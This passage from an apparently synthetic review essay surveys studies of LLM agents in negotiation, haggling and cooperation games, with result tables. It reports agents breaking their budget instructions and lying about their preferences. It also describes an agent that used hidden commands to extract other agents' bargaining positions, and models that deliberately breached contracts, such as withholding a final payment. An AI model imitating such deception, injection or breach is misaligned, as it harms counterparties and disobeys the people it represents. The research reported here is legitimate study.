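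For a Toyota Camry with a retail price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596, the lowest budget is about $17,277. At that budget, no price can satisfy both agents' instructions, so they should walk away. The next table shows the percentage of negotiations in which they broke those instructions.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Price above the buyer's budget | Price below the seller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
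| o3 | Yes | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | Yes | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The three reasoning models had the lowest rates of selling below cost, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rates of budget violations. GPT-4o-mini's low rate may partly reflect how few deals it closed. The weakest models did worst on both measures. As with the supply-chain tiers, Zhu and colleagues compare models that differ in general capability, so the results do not isolate the effect of reasoning.

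Some buyers also paid more than the retail price when their budget was generous. Sellers often asked for the budget early, and buyers revealed it even though their prompt told them not to unless necessary. Sellers then raised their price towards it. The three reasoning models never overpaid, but the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 didn't either. Overpaying by $1,000 moves $1,000 from the buyer to the seller, so avoiding it protects the buyer but doesn't change the joint payoff.

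Harder bargaining can lower the joint payoff by preventing sales. o3 got the best prices overall, both as a buyer and as a seller, but its deal rate as a seller was below average at every budget level. Some of the failed deals were impossible, so o3 was right to refuse them. Others must have been sales that would have benefited both sides, since an acceptable price existed whenever the buyer's budget exceeded the wholesale cost.

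### When the stronger agent is the exploiter

The ability to recognise a bad deal also helps an agent impose one on another agent. In earlier experiments, reasoning led a model to defect against an unconditional cooperator, and o1 agents free-rode on GPT-4o agents in mixed groups. Zhu and colleagues measured the same risk in sales negotiations by pairing DeepSeek-R1 with weaker models. Weaker buyers paid an R1 seller 1% to 2% more than R1 buyers did, and weaker sellers accepted 7% to 14% less from an R1 buyer than R1 sellers did.

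Those percentages refer to the price, so the effect on profit can be much larger. As a buyer, R1 got an average of 6.1% off the retail price from a copy of itself and 17.4% off from GPT-3.5. On the Camry, the seller's profit would be about $3,750 with the first discount and $715 with the second, and the buyer would gain what the seller lost.

A more capable model doesn't always take a larger share of the surplus. When Liang and Xu paired flagship models from different companies, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller. But OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took a larger share than the weaker GPT-5-mini, both as a buyer and as a seller.

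| Seller | Buyer | Seller's share of the surplus realised | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 37.9% |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 are both reasoning models, so this again compares capability. Two copies of GPT-5-mini realised 94.0% of the available surplus, mixed pairs averaged 96.8%, and two copies of GPT-5.2 realised 98.2%. If only the buyer switches to GPT-5.2, the total rises slightly, but the seller's share of the available surplus falls from roughly 55% to 46%. The seller then has a strong reason to switch too. If both switch, the seller gets about 61% and the buyer about 37%, slightly less than the 39% the buyer got when both used GPT-5-mini.

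## Does reasoning find deals that leave both negotiators better off?

Haggling over a price only divides the joint payoff, but an integrative deal, like Ana and Ben's over the workshop and the van, increases it. Negotiation researchers use "creating value" to mean finding such deals and "claiming value" to mean getting more of the payoff for oneself. An agent can be good at creating value but bad at claiming it, or the reverse.

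### Both activities in one small deal

*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two players divide one book, two hats and two balls. Each player knows only how much the items are worth to itself.

| | Book | Each hat | Each ball | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Player B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The joint payoff is highest when each item goes to the player who values it more, so B should get the book and A both balls. Each hat is worth 1 to either player, so who gets the hats doesn't change the total. Three of the 18 ways to divide all five items therefore reach the maximum of 16. The table shows these three and two others.

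| A gets | B gets | A's score | B's score | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both balls, both hats | Book | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Both balls, one hat | Book, one hat | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Both balls | Book, both hats | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| One ball, one hat | Book, one ball, one hat | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Nothing | Everything | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Moving a ball from B to A creates 3 points. Moving a hat only transfers a point from one player to the other.

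Neither player can find the best deals from its own values alone. In the example, A tells B that it values balls most, then hats, and doesn't value the book. B replies that it values the book most, and values hats and balls less and equally. Suppose they are considering a split in which each gets a ball and a hat, and B also gets the book. A ball is worth 3 points more to A than a hat, and B values the two equally, so A can offer its hat for B's ball. This trade would raise A's score from 5 to 8 and leave B's at 8. To find it, A needs to know only how B ranks the items, not B's exact values. In the actual negotiation, B sees the opportunity first and proposes a split worth 9 points to A and 7 to B, which A accepts.

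This deal leaves both players better off than no deal, which would give them nothing. Compared with the split worth 5 and 8, however, A gains 4 points and B loses 1. No division gives both players more than that split, although three have a higher total.

### The same games with reasoning on and off

Hakimov and colleagues used such deals in a game called Deal or No Deal. Two copies of a model exchange up to five messages each, and then each secretly submits a list of the items it wants. If there are enough items for both lists, each player scores the value of its items; otherwise both get zero. The prompt tells the players to maximise the sum of their scores in the cooperative mode, and their own scores in the semi-competitive mode. The models played 20 deals in each mode, in English, German and Italian.

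The other two games were Clean Up and Air Balloon Survival. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two have to move objects until their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, they agree on which items to keep on a sinking balloon with a weight limit, and each has hidden values for the items. Its quality score is the harmonic mean of the two players' results, so an even outcome scores higher than a lopsided one with the same average. Some of the balloon prompts also asked for written strategic reasoning, so the models may have reasoned explicitly in that game even with their reasoning mode off.

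The table gives scores out of 100, without reasoning to the left of each arrow and with it to the right. The last column averages all three games and languages.

| Model | Deal or No Deal, English | Clean Up, English | Air Balloon, English | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.3 → 87.9 | 75.2 → 99.8 | 80.1 → 98.0 | 61.1 → 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23.7 → 75.7 | 77.3 → 96.6 | 82.2 → 97.5 | 61.4 → 90.5 |
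| Claude 4 | 90.1 → 94.4 | 81.9 → 85.5 | 26.2 → 83.8 | 62.6 → 86.6 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 22.5 → 57.9 | 35.8 → 87.9 | 0 → 88.7 | 19.0 → 75.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 4.0 → 18.5 | 35.1 → 28.5 | 13.2 → 14.3 | 10.8 → 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5 → 24.3 | 28.1 → 4.1 | 40.9 → 2.3 | 35.7 → 15.1 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5's improvement from reasoning as 31.4%. Its score rose by 31.4 points, from 61.1 to 92.5, which is a relative increase of about 51%.

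The Llama comparison is the weakest test of reasoning. The reasoning version is a separate model, made by training Llama on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so the training, rather than the reasoning, may have caused the drop. The Qwen-3 comparison also used a separate version for each condition.

### More deals, but hardly better ones

The score multiplies the share of games that a model played within the rules by the average quality of the outcome in those games. A model can therefore lose points through bad formatting as well as bad bargaining. In the English semi-competitive games, for example, the original Llama kept to the rules in 55% of games and had a quality score of 69, for a combined score of 38. The reasoning version kept to the rules in 80% of games but made much worse deals, with a quality score of 24 and a combined score of 19.

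In the cooperative mode, quality is the joint payoff divided by the highest possible joint payoff, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. Dividing the average quality by the share of games that ended in a deal gives the average quality of the deals reached. The next table shows this for the English cooperative games, with the results without reasoning again on the left. The last column is approximate because the published percentages are rounded.

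| Model | Games within the rules, % | Of these, ended in a deal, % | Joint payoff, % of maximum | Joint payoff when there was a deal, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 → 100 | 42 → 89 | 40 → 87 | 95 → 98 |
| GPT-5 mini | 95 → 100 | 17 → 95 | 16 → 91 | 94 → 96 |
| Claude 4 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 95 | 99 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 100 → 90 | 25 → 78 | 24 → 77 | 96 → 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 → 100 | 69 → 35 | 61 → 30 | 88 → 86 |

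Reasoning more than doubled GPT-5's joint payoff, but almost all of the gain came from reaching more deals. The deals it made without reasoning were already worth about 95% of the maximum, which isn't very demanding, since even the imperfect split in the book example reaches 81%. Reasoning may have helped a little with finding the best division, which GPT-5 found in 14 of 17 deals with reasoning and 5 of 8 without, but these numbers are too small to be sure.

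Most of GPT-5's failures without reasoning occurred because players agreed on a division and then submitted a different one. This ruined 11 of 20 cooperative games and 12 of 18 semi-competitive ones, compared with one game in each mode when reasoning was on. Sometimes a player submitted its partner's list, and sometimes it asked for everything. The players had already found a joint gain and lost it when they submitted their divisions, so a rule that made the agreed split binding could have saved many of these deals without any reasoning.

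Reasoning had the opposite effect on Llama. The original model's games lasted about nine messages, but the reasoning version submitted a proposal without any discussion in 12 of 20 cooperative games. Nemotron almost always did the same, with or without reasoning. Nemotron's reasoning often included the correct observation that the other player's values were unknown, but not the idea of asking about them.

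Claude 4 already scored near the maximum in English, and its score there fell slightly with reasoning, by about one game in 20. Across the three languages, its average score in the cooperative mode rose from 85 to 88, while GPT-5's rose from 31 to 84.

### Pursuing one's own score

Cooperative play is an easy case for the claim that reasoning benefits both sides, because the prompt asks for the highest total. The semi-competitive mode is a better test of the self-interest claim, but its quality score does not measure the joint payoff. It is

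1 − (largest gain available to one player at no cost to the other) / (highest score either player could get).

In the book example, the split worth 5 and 8 scores 1 − 3/10 = 0.7, because A could gain 3 points without hurting B. But a deal in which B takes everything scores a perfect 1 because it is Pareto-efficient, even though its joint payoff is only 10, compared with 13 for the split.

With reasoning, GPT-5's quality score in the English semi-competitive games rose from 26 to 88. Again, the gain came from more agreements, which rose from 28% to 95% of games. Average quality in the games that ended in a deal was about 93 with or without reasoning. GPT-5 mini is an exception, because the average quality of its deals rose from about 70 to 94. Without reasoning, its players left items unclaimed in five games and took items that were worthless to them in three. For example, if player A keeps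 the book, A gains nothing and B misses out on 6 points.

The change of instruction also affected what the players told each other. With reasoning, GPT-5 stated its exact values in every cooperative game but in none of the 20 semi-competitive ones. It gave a rough idea of its preferences in 15 of those and revealed nothing about them in the other 5. Without reasoning, it gave exact values in 4 of 18 semi-competitive games. Reasoning made GPT-5 more guarded, but it still reached Pareto-efficient deals in 70% of games.

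Reasoning did not make GPT-5 or Claude 4 less honest, even when they were told to pursue their own score. GPT-5 with reasoning never misrepresented its preferences in these games. Claude 4 misrepresented its preferences in 5 of 20 semi-competitive games without reasoning and in none with it. However, two copies of a model dividing hats and balls have little to gain by lying.

### What an extra unit of joint payoff costs

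The abstract of *The Price of Thought* says reasoning increased GPT-5's cost by nearly 400%, which would make it almost five times as expensive, but the main text says it was almost four times as expensive. Using the lower figure, each point of GPT-5's overall score cost about 2.6 times as much with reasoning as without.

The cooperative deals give a better idea of what it costs to raise the joint payoff. If GPT-5's costs also quadrupled in those games, which the paper doesn't report separately, reasoning raised its score from 31 to 84 for an extra three times the original cost. Each additional point then cost about 1.7 times as much as a point without reasoning. Claude 4 gained only three points, so a fourfold increase in cost would have made each additional point about 85 times as expensive as a point without reasoning. Reasoning therefore costs much less per point gained when a model often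 fails without it than when the model already does well.

Whether reasoning is worth its cost also depends on the size of the deal. If the best possible deal is worth V to the two sides together, these results suggest that GPT-5's reasoning pays for itself as long as it adds less than about 0.53V to the cost. For Claude 4 the limit is about 0.03V, so its reasoning could still be worthwhile for a large supply contract, but probably not for the sale of a used lamp.

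Longer reasoning also isn't necessarily more useful. Qwen-3 wrote almost four times as much as most of the other models, but much of its reasoning was repetitive. Hakimov and colleagues used GPT-5 to check a sample of reasoning texts, and it flagged 60.3% of Qwen-3's for repeating the same thought or action at least three times, compared with 0.2% of Claude 4's. GPT-5 mini scored within two points of GPT-5 overall, and Hakimov and colleagues call it the most cost-efficient commercial model.

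When an agent's reasoning creates value, its owner pays for the reasoning but shares the gain with the other side, so owners may buy too little of it. When two agents haggle over a price, more reasoning can only shift money between them or save a deal that would otherwise fail. If both owners pay for more reasoning and the price ends up the same, both are worse off.

### Making the pie larger

Models that already reach agreement reliably can improve the joint payoff only through better terms. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested this with negotiations from business school courses. They subtract from each side's payoff what it would get if talks failed, which leaves its surplus, s. The total pie is the sum of both surpluses, and the pie share is the part that one side gets:

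P = s₁ + s₂ and p₁ = s₁ / P.

One measure of value creation is the negotiators' combined value, P, divided by the largest combined value possible. In a job-offer negotiation with several issues, 23 pairs of trained students averaged 87.4% of that maximum.

Each model then negotiated with a copy of itself 20 times without scaffolding and 20 times with it. The scaffolding had the model keep track of the talks, infer what the other side wanted, and plan its goals and tactics for each round before writing a message. The table gives results for eight of the 13 models.

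| Model | Ordinary, % of largest pie | With scaffolding, % of largest pie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 |
| Grok-3 | 85.4 | 96.2 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 84.2 | 93.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5 | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 89.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 90.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4 | 86.0 |

Without scaffolding, GPT-5 did significantly better than the students, while Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4.1 and several other models did significantly worse. With scaffolding, no model did significantly worse than the students. The improvement over play without scaffolding was statistically clear for Grok-3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, among others, but not for GPT-5, which had little room to improve.

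This result is better evidence of value creation than GPT-5's gains in Deal or No Deal. Zhu, Cui and colleagues had already excluded models that could not reach a valid agreement in this negotiation, so the higher combined value probably reflects better terms more than extra deals. They also compared each model with itself, with and without the scaffolding. But the scaffolding gave the models running notes as well as prompts to reason, so some of the gain may come from better memory. Ramesh and colleagues' Hanabi players also lost points when they had to keep track of the game themselves.

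When different models met, Zhu, Cui and colleagues ranked them by pie share instead, meaning the fraction of the deal's total points that each agent won. An agent that gets 60% of a 50-point pie has a higher share than one that gets 45% of a 100-point pie, but it earns 30 points instead of 45, and its partner earns 20 instead of 55. A high rank is therefore evidence of skill at claiming value. Scaffolding lifted ERNIE-4.5 from 12th to 7th place in the multi-issue negotiations, but the study ranked ordinary and scaffolded agents separately, so the ranks don't show what happens when only one side has scaffolding.

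The study's findings on honesty are also less reassuring than those from Deal or No Deal. Lie rates were about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but much lower for models from xAI. Agents have more reason to bluff about things like competing offers in business negotiations than when they are dividing hats and balls.

### Agreement without much joint gain

Agents that reason explicitly about the other side can still miss most of the possible gains. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on AgenticPay, a set of 160 trading tasks in online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rental. Before each message, an agent writes down what it thinks the other side's hidden preferences are, then proposes a complete contract with a price and other terms.

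As in Liang and Xu's supply contracts, only the terms other than price can change the joint payoff. Suppose each extra month on a lease costs the tenant 10 in lost flexibility and saves the landlord 40 in finding new tenants. Twelve extra months cost the tenant 120 and save the landlord 480, so they add 360 to the joint payoff. If the landlord also lowers the total rent by 300, each side gets 180 of that gain, so both have a reason to accept the longer lease.

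The tenant doesn't know that the landlord values a month at 40, but it can find out whether a trade is possible by offering two contracts that are equally good for itself, the current one and one with twelve extra months for 120 less. The landlord will choose the longer lease because it gains 360 from it. The tenant can then infer that the landlord values the extra months at more than 120 and ask for a larger reduction.

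Liu, Gu and colleagues found that agents usually reached agreement but often failed to discover preferences that allowed mutually beneficial trades, or to make those trades. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100. The score depends partly on how quickly agents agree and gives disproportionate weight to deals with a high joint payoff, so it isn't the percentage of available surplus they captured. Scores fell by an average of 5.7 points in markets with more participants. A valid agreement only has to leave neither side with a negative payoff, so it can be very uneven.

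These agents all wrote out what they thought the other side wanted, so this step is not enough to find the best contracts. They might still have done worse without it. *PieArena* is more informative on that question because it measured the same models with and without this step.

### Tests that leave little to gain together

The rules of some negotiation tests leave little room for value creation. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a test in which six parties negotiate over five issues in the construction of a sports complex. One party proposes the final deal. The others accept it automatically if it gives them at least their minimum score, and the deal goes through if five parties accept, including the two with a veto.

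The basic game has 720 possible deals, of which 77 are acceptable. García and colleagues found that 62 of those 77 are Pareto-efficient. They conclude that the agents' task is to find any acceptable deal rather than the best one. A harder version leaves more room to improve on an acceptable deal, because only 34 of its 89 acceptable deals are Pareto-efficient.

In the basic game, the collective score of acceptable deals ranges from 51.5 to 69.8, so the best deal scores about a third higher than the worst. Agents could therefore raise the collective score considerably, but usually only by making at least one party worse off.

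Reasoning did seem to help the agents reach acceptable deals. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 3 of 10 games with a prompt that included no reasoning steps. Five other prompts asked for different combinations of steps, such as inferring the others' preferences, choosing between proposals and planning, and each succeeded in 7 or 8 of 10. More steps weren't better, since the most successful prompt left out calculating the scores of earlier deals and drawing up candidate proposals. The proposing agent gave up some of its own score to raise the collective score with that prompt, whereas agents tended to favor deals that benefited themselves when the prompt included every step.

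But each of these successful deals gave one of the six parties less than its minimum, which is usually what that party would get if the talks failed. Reasoning helped the other five reach a deal that probably left the sixth worse off, so counting successful deals overstates how often everyone benefited.

The test also provides little evidence about negotiation. When García and colleagues had the proposing agent work without hearing from the others, GPT-4o mini found an acceptable deal in 8 or 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 8 of 10 when all six agents talked. The descriptions of the parties already suggest what they want. An environmental group, for instance, will oppose permanent damage. Talking matters more when such clues are absent. In *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024), which tested models that reasoned step by step, four rounds of negotiation improved results in most games, including the stag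 hunt and the battle of the sexes.

### Who gains when only one side reasons well

Copies of a model have the same abilities, so negotiations between them can't show whether a better reasoner shares the gains. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which has no built-in reasoning, and each negotiated with all the others. In about 120,000 negotiations, they bargained over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The lease and the job offer each involved several issues to negotiate, which left room to create value.

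The prompt with the best combined results told the agent to prepare for each negotiation with chain-of-thought reasoning. The agent was to set its priorities, value each item, choose a walk-away point, consider what the other side wanted and compare strategies. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its partners' opinion of the negotiation.

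These ranks suggest that the agent created a large joint payoff and took a good part of it without leaving its partners dissatisfied. They don't show how many points the partners earned, and a partner can be satisfied with a poor deal. The result also comes from a single winning prompt, which included instructions to keep the agent's analysis secret. Vaccaro and colleagues did not test the prompt without the reasoning, so its advice on how to prepare may have mattered more than writing out the analysis.

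The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands in its prompt to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for better terms. Its partners' ratings put it in the bottom 4%.

An agent's manner also affected the joint payoff and how it was split. Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest). Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they also created more value and earned more points overall. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they made but created less value with their partners, so their partners got a smaller share of a smaller total.

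A warm agent can earn less per deal but more overall. Suppose every deal is worth 100 points. A warm agent that agrees 80% of the time and keeps 45 points per deal averages 36 per negotiation, while a cold agent that agrees 60% of the time and keeps 55 averages 33. The warm agent's partner averages 44, and the cold agent's partner averages 27. In this example, both sides do better when the agent is warm because more negotiations succeed.

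The people who wrote the prompts chose how warm to make them, and warm prompts may have differed in ways besides warmth. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which researchers set an agent's warmth and dominance directly and vary them in small steps.

Better calculation can also make an agent more aggressive. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents, which use probabilities to update their beliefs. The Bayesian agents extracted the most surplus by making aggressive proposals, which others often rejected. These agents were not language models reasoning in text, so the result shows only that an agent can be good at calculating without being generous.

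The example of the book and the balls shows that a higher joint payoff can leave one player worse off. Suppose only A works out that it should have both balls, and without its reasoning the players would have settled on 5 points for A and 8 for B. A could offer both hats in return, which would leave B with 8. If A kept the hats, A would get 10 points and B would get 6. A's reasoning raises the joint payoff from 13 to 16 either way, but B loses 2 points if A keeps the hats. Hakimov and colleagues always gave both players the same reasoning setting. They could measure how often one player's reasoning leaves the other worse off by pairing GPT-5 with reasoning on against GPT-5 with reasoning off.

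## Can contracts, mediators and reputation turn self-interested reasoning into joint gains?

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a self-interested player that reasons correctly defects, so better reasoning can only make defection more reliable. But if a rule changes the consequences of each move, the same reasoning can lead the player to cooperate.

### What each rule does to the calculation

In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 10 and its partner 0. An enforceable contract signed by both players could deduct f points from anyone who defects. If the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 8 and defecting earns 10 − f, so cooperating is better when f is above 2. If the partner defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 5 − f, so cooperating is better only when f is above 5. A penalty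 above 5 therefore makes cooperating better whatever the partner does. With a penalty between 2 and 5, a player should cooperate only if it expects its partner to cooperate too, as in a stag hunt.

The threshold stays at 5 if the defector pays the penalty to its partner. The table shows the payoffs with a penalty of 6. In the middle column, the cooperator's points come first.

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
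|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 8, 8 | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |
| Penalty goes to an outsider | 8, 8 | 0, 4 | −1, −1 |
| Penalty goes to the partner | 8, 8 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |

Under either contract, two players who calculate correctly both cooperate, so nobody pays anything. If one defects, a penalty paid to an outsider lowers the joint payoff, while a payment between the players leaves it unchanged.

A mediator is a third party that chooses moves for the players who delegate to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player's own payoffs are then as follows.

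| Own choice | Partner delegates | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Defect | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Delegating never earns less than defecting, and it earns 3 points more if the partner also delegates. A mediator that cooperated even for a lone delegator would fail, because the other player could choose not to delegate and earn 10 points.

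Reputation works through future partners. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a game in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The two then switch roles and meet new partners, and no pair meets twice. Suppose everyone helps only recipients who have never refused to help, and each player values a payoff in the next round at γ times a payoff now. A player that always helps can expect

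−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

A player that refuses gets no help from then on, so it can expect a payoff of 0. Helping is worthwhile, then, if γ is at least c/b. If helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives the partner 6, a payoff in the next round must count for at least a third as much as one now. But this works only if later partners learn about refusals and the game has no known last round. Otherwise, as Zhu, Lin and colleagues prove, self-interested players never help.

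### Six models under four rules

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to compare these three rules with repeated play against the same partner, using four social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, players got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The other three games, the traveler's dilemma, the trust game and the three-player public goods game, also appear in Liu and colleagues' study.

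The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompt told the non-reasoning Gemini to give only its answer and told all the others to reason step by step. Every combination of models played each game three times. With repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the last three rounds.

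To choose a contract or mediator, each agent proposed one, and then all the agents voted for the proposals they approved of. The winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it, while each agent could choose whether to delegate to the winning mediator.

The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the paper's average payoffs.

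| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Same partner every round | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| New partners, own record visible | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| New partners, fuller record visible | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

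In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each cooperator adds the same amount to the total, so the percentages are also cooperation rates (with later rounds counting for less in repeated play). In the trust game, the percentages are a poor measure of the second player's cooperation, because once the first player invests, the pair gets 20 points whether the second player shares them equally or keeps them all.

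Contracts and mediators did best on average, though repetition beat both in the trust game. When partners changed, cooperation fell sharply, and agents in the traveler's dilemma earned slightly less than with no rule. Without a rule, the recent models defected whether or not they reasoned, so those results don't show that stronger reasoners cooperate less.

The only direct comparison of reasoning is between two versions of Gemini. On the same scale, Gemini's own payoff under mediation was 87% with reasoning and 85% without. Under repetition, it was 63% with reasoning and 65% without. Under contracts, it was 106% with reasoning and 114% without, because other players' payments can lift an agent above the cooperative payoff. Given the margins of error, none of these differences is clear. GPT-4o reasoned step by step but reached only 24% under mediation. Using these rules well therefore seems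 to depend more on a model's general ability than on whether it writes out its reasoning.

The models that did write out their reasoning mostly gave selfish reasons for their choices. Another language model classified these reasons, most often as maximising one's own payoff or finding a stable strategy. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated populations in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Without a rule, the average payoff fell from 7% to 2% as the more cooperative GPT-4o disappeared from the population. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 99%, so competition for individual payoffs increased the joint payoff under these rules.

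A higher joint payoff did not always benefit every agent. In the public goods game with contracts, the average across agents was 1.44 points, close to the maximum possible average of 1.5. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected, while Qwen averaged 1.78. Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

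### Why reputation helped less

The models did worse with the fuller record, which includes what earlier partners had done before, though in theory it should have worked better. An agent that defects to punish a known defector has a defection on its own record, and only the fuller record shows that the punishment was deserved.

The agents also gave each other little reason to build a good record. When partners changed, they cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history. In their reasoning, they mentioned uncertainty about others' intentions or strategies in 58% of cases, far more often than under the other rules.

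In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts are easier to use than records because they state the new incentives outright, whereas an agent has to work out what a record means. The agents also had no way to agree on how to interpret records. He cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each rule, and that other versions could change the ranking.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues tested a version in which agents create reputations themselves, whereas in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects* the researchers assigned them. After each interaction, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. This gossip consistently raised cooperation and collective welfare across eight models. Zhu, Lin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are not inherently less cooperative. In their experiments,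 these models cooperated when reputation made it worthwhile and withheld help when it did not, while non-reasoning chat models often helped even at a loss to themselves.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Without gossip, a self-interested agent should never help, and two of the four chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, never did. But GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. Every agent also had a step for reflecting on its experience, so the chat models did more than answer directly.

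### Contracts that nobody enforces

The penalty calculation assumes that defectors pay. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all with high reasoning effort, acted as customer and supplier and negotiated catering contracts covering 11 simulated weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. Only the other side's reaction held either party to the contract. In some environments, ingredient prices varied, food spoiled and part of each order failed to arrive.

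The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. Sajja and colleagues valued each contract by what both sides could expect if they kept to it. When nothing was random, the contracts were close to Pareto-efficient.

With little or no randomness, all nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. With high randomness, seven of the nine did so when the customer valued the food highly, but only three did when the customer valued it little. Overall, 15.1% of the contracts did not benefit both sides.

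This is partly because uncertainty reduces the possible gain. The low-value customer values a pizza at $12. In the predictable setting, the ingredients cost $4, so each pizza adds $8 to the joint payoff. In the most uncertain setting, they cost $6 on average, and about a quarter of what the supplier pays for never arrives. That raises the cost per pizza to roughly $8 before spoilage, leaving a gain of at most about $4. A small error in the price or quantity can then leave one side worse off.

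Even so, a simple program that starts with high demands and lowers them as the deadline approaches found better deals in the same environment. Its contracts benefited both sides, and neither side revealed its private information. The models also rarely added contingency clauses, such as a lower payment after a short delivery, unless the prompt suggested them. These clauses made the contracts hardly any more reliable.

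To study compliance separately, Sajja and colleagues gave the models 180 prepared contracts. Each model's partner was a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it. The table shows the results for suppliers.

| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.7 |
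| Program that tries to comply | 2.8% | $49.0 |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. By then, it had no future deliveries to lose. Withholding the payment benefits the customer at the supplier's expense but doesn't change their joint payoff. A supplier's breach can reduce the joint payoff. In one game, Claude Opus 5 stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, although the customer may have valued the food at more than those costs.

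A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 93.6% of customers' breaches and 55.6% of suppliers' breaches as deliberate. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games, but the models then usually earned less. The study did not test the models without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning caused the breaches, but high reasoning effort did not prevent them.

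### Getting agents to adopt the rule

A rule can raise the joint payoff only if it applies, and the studies differ in who decides that.

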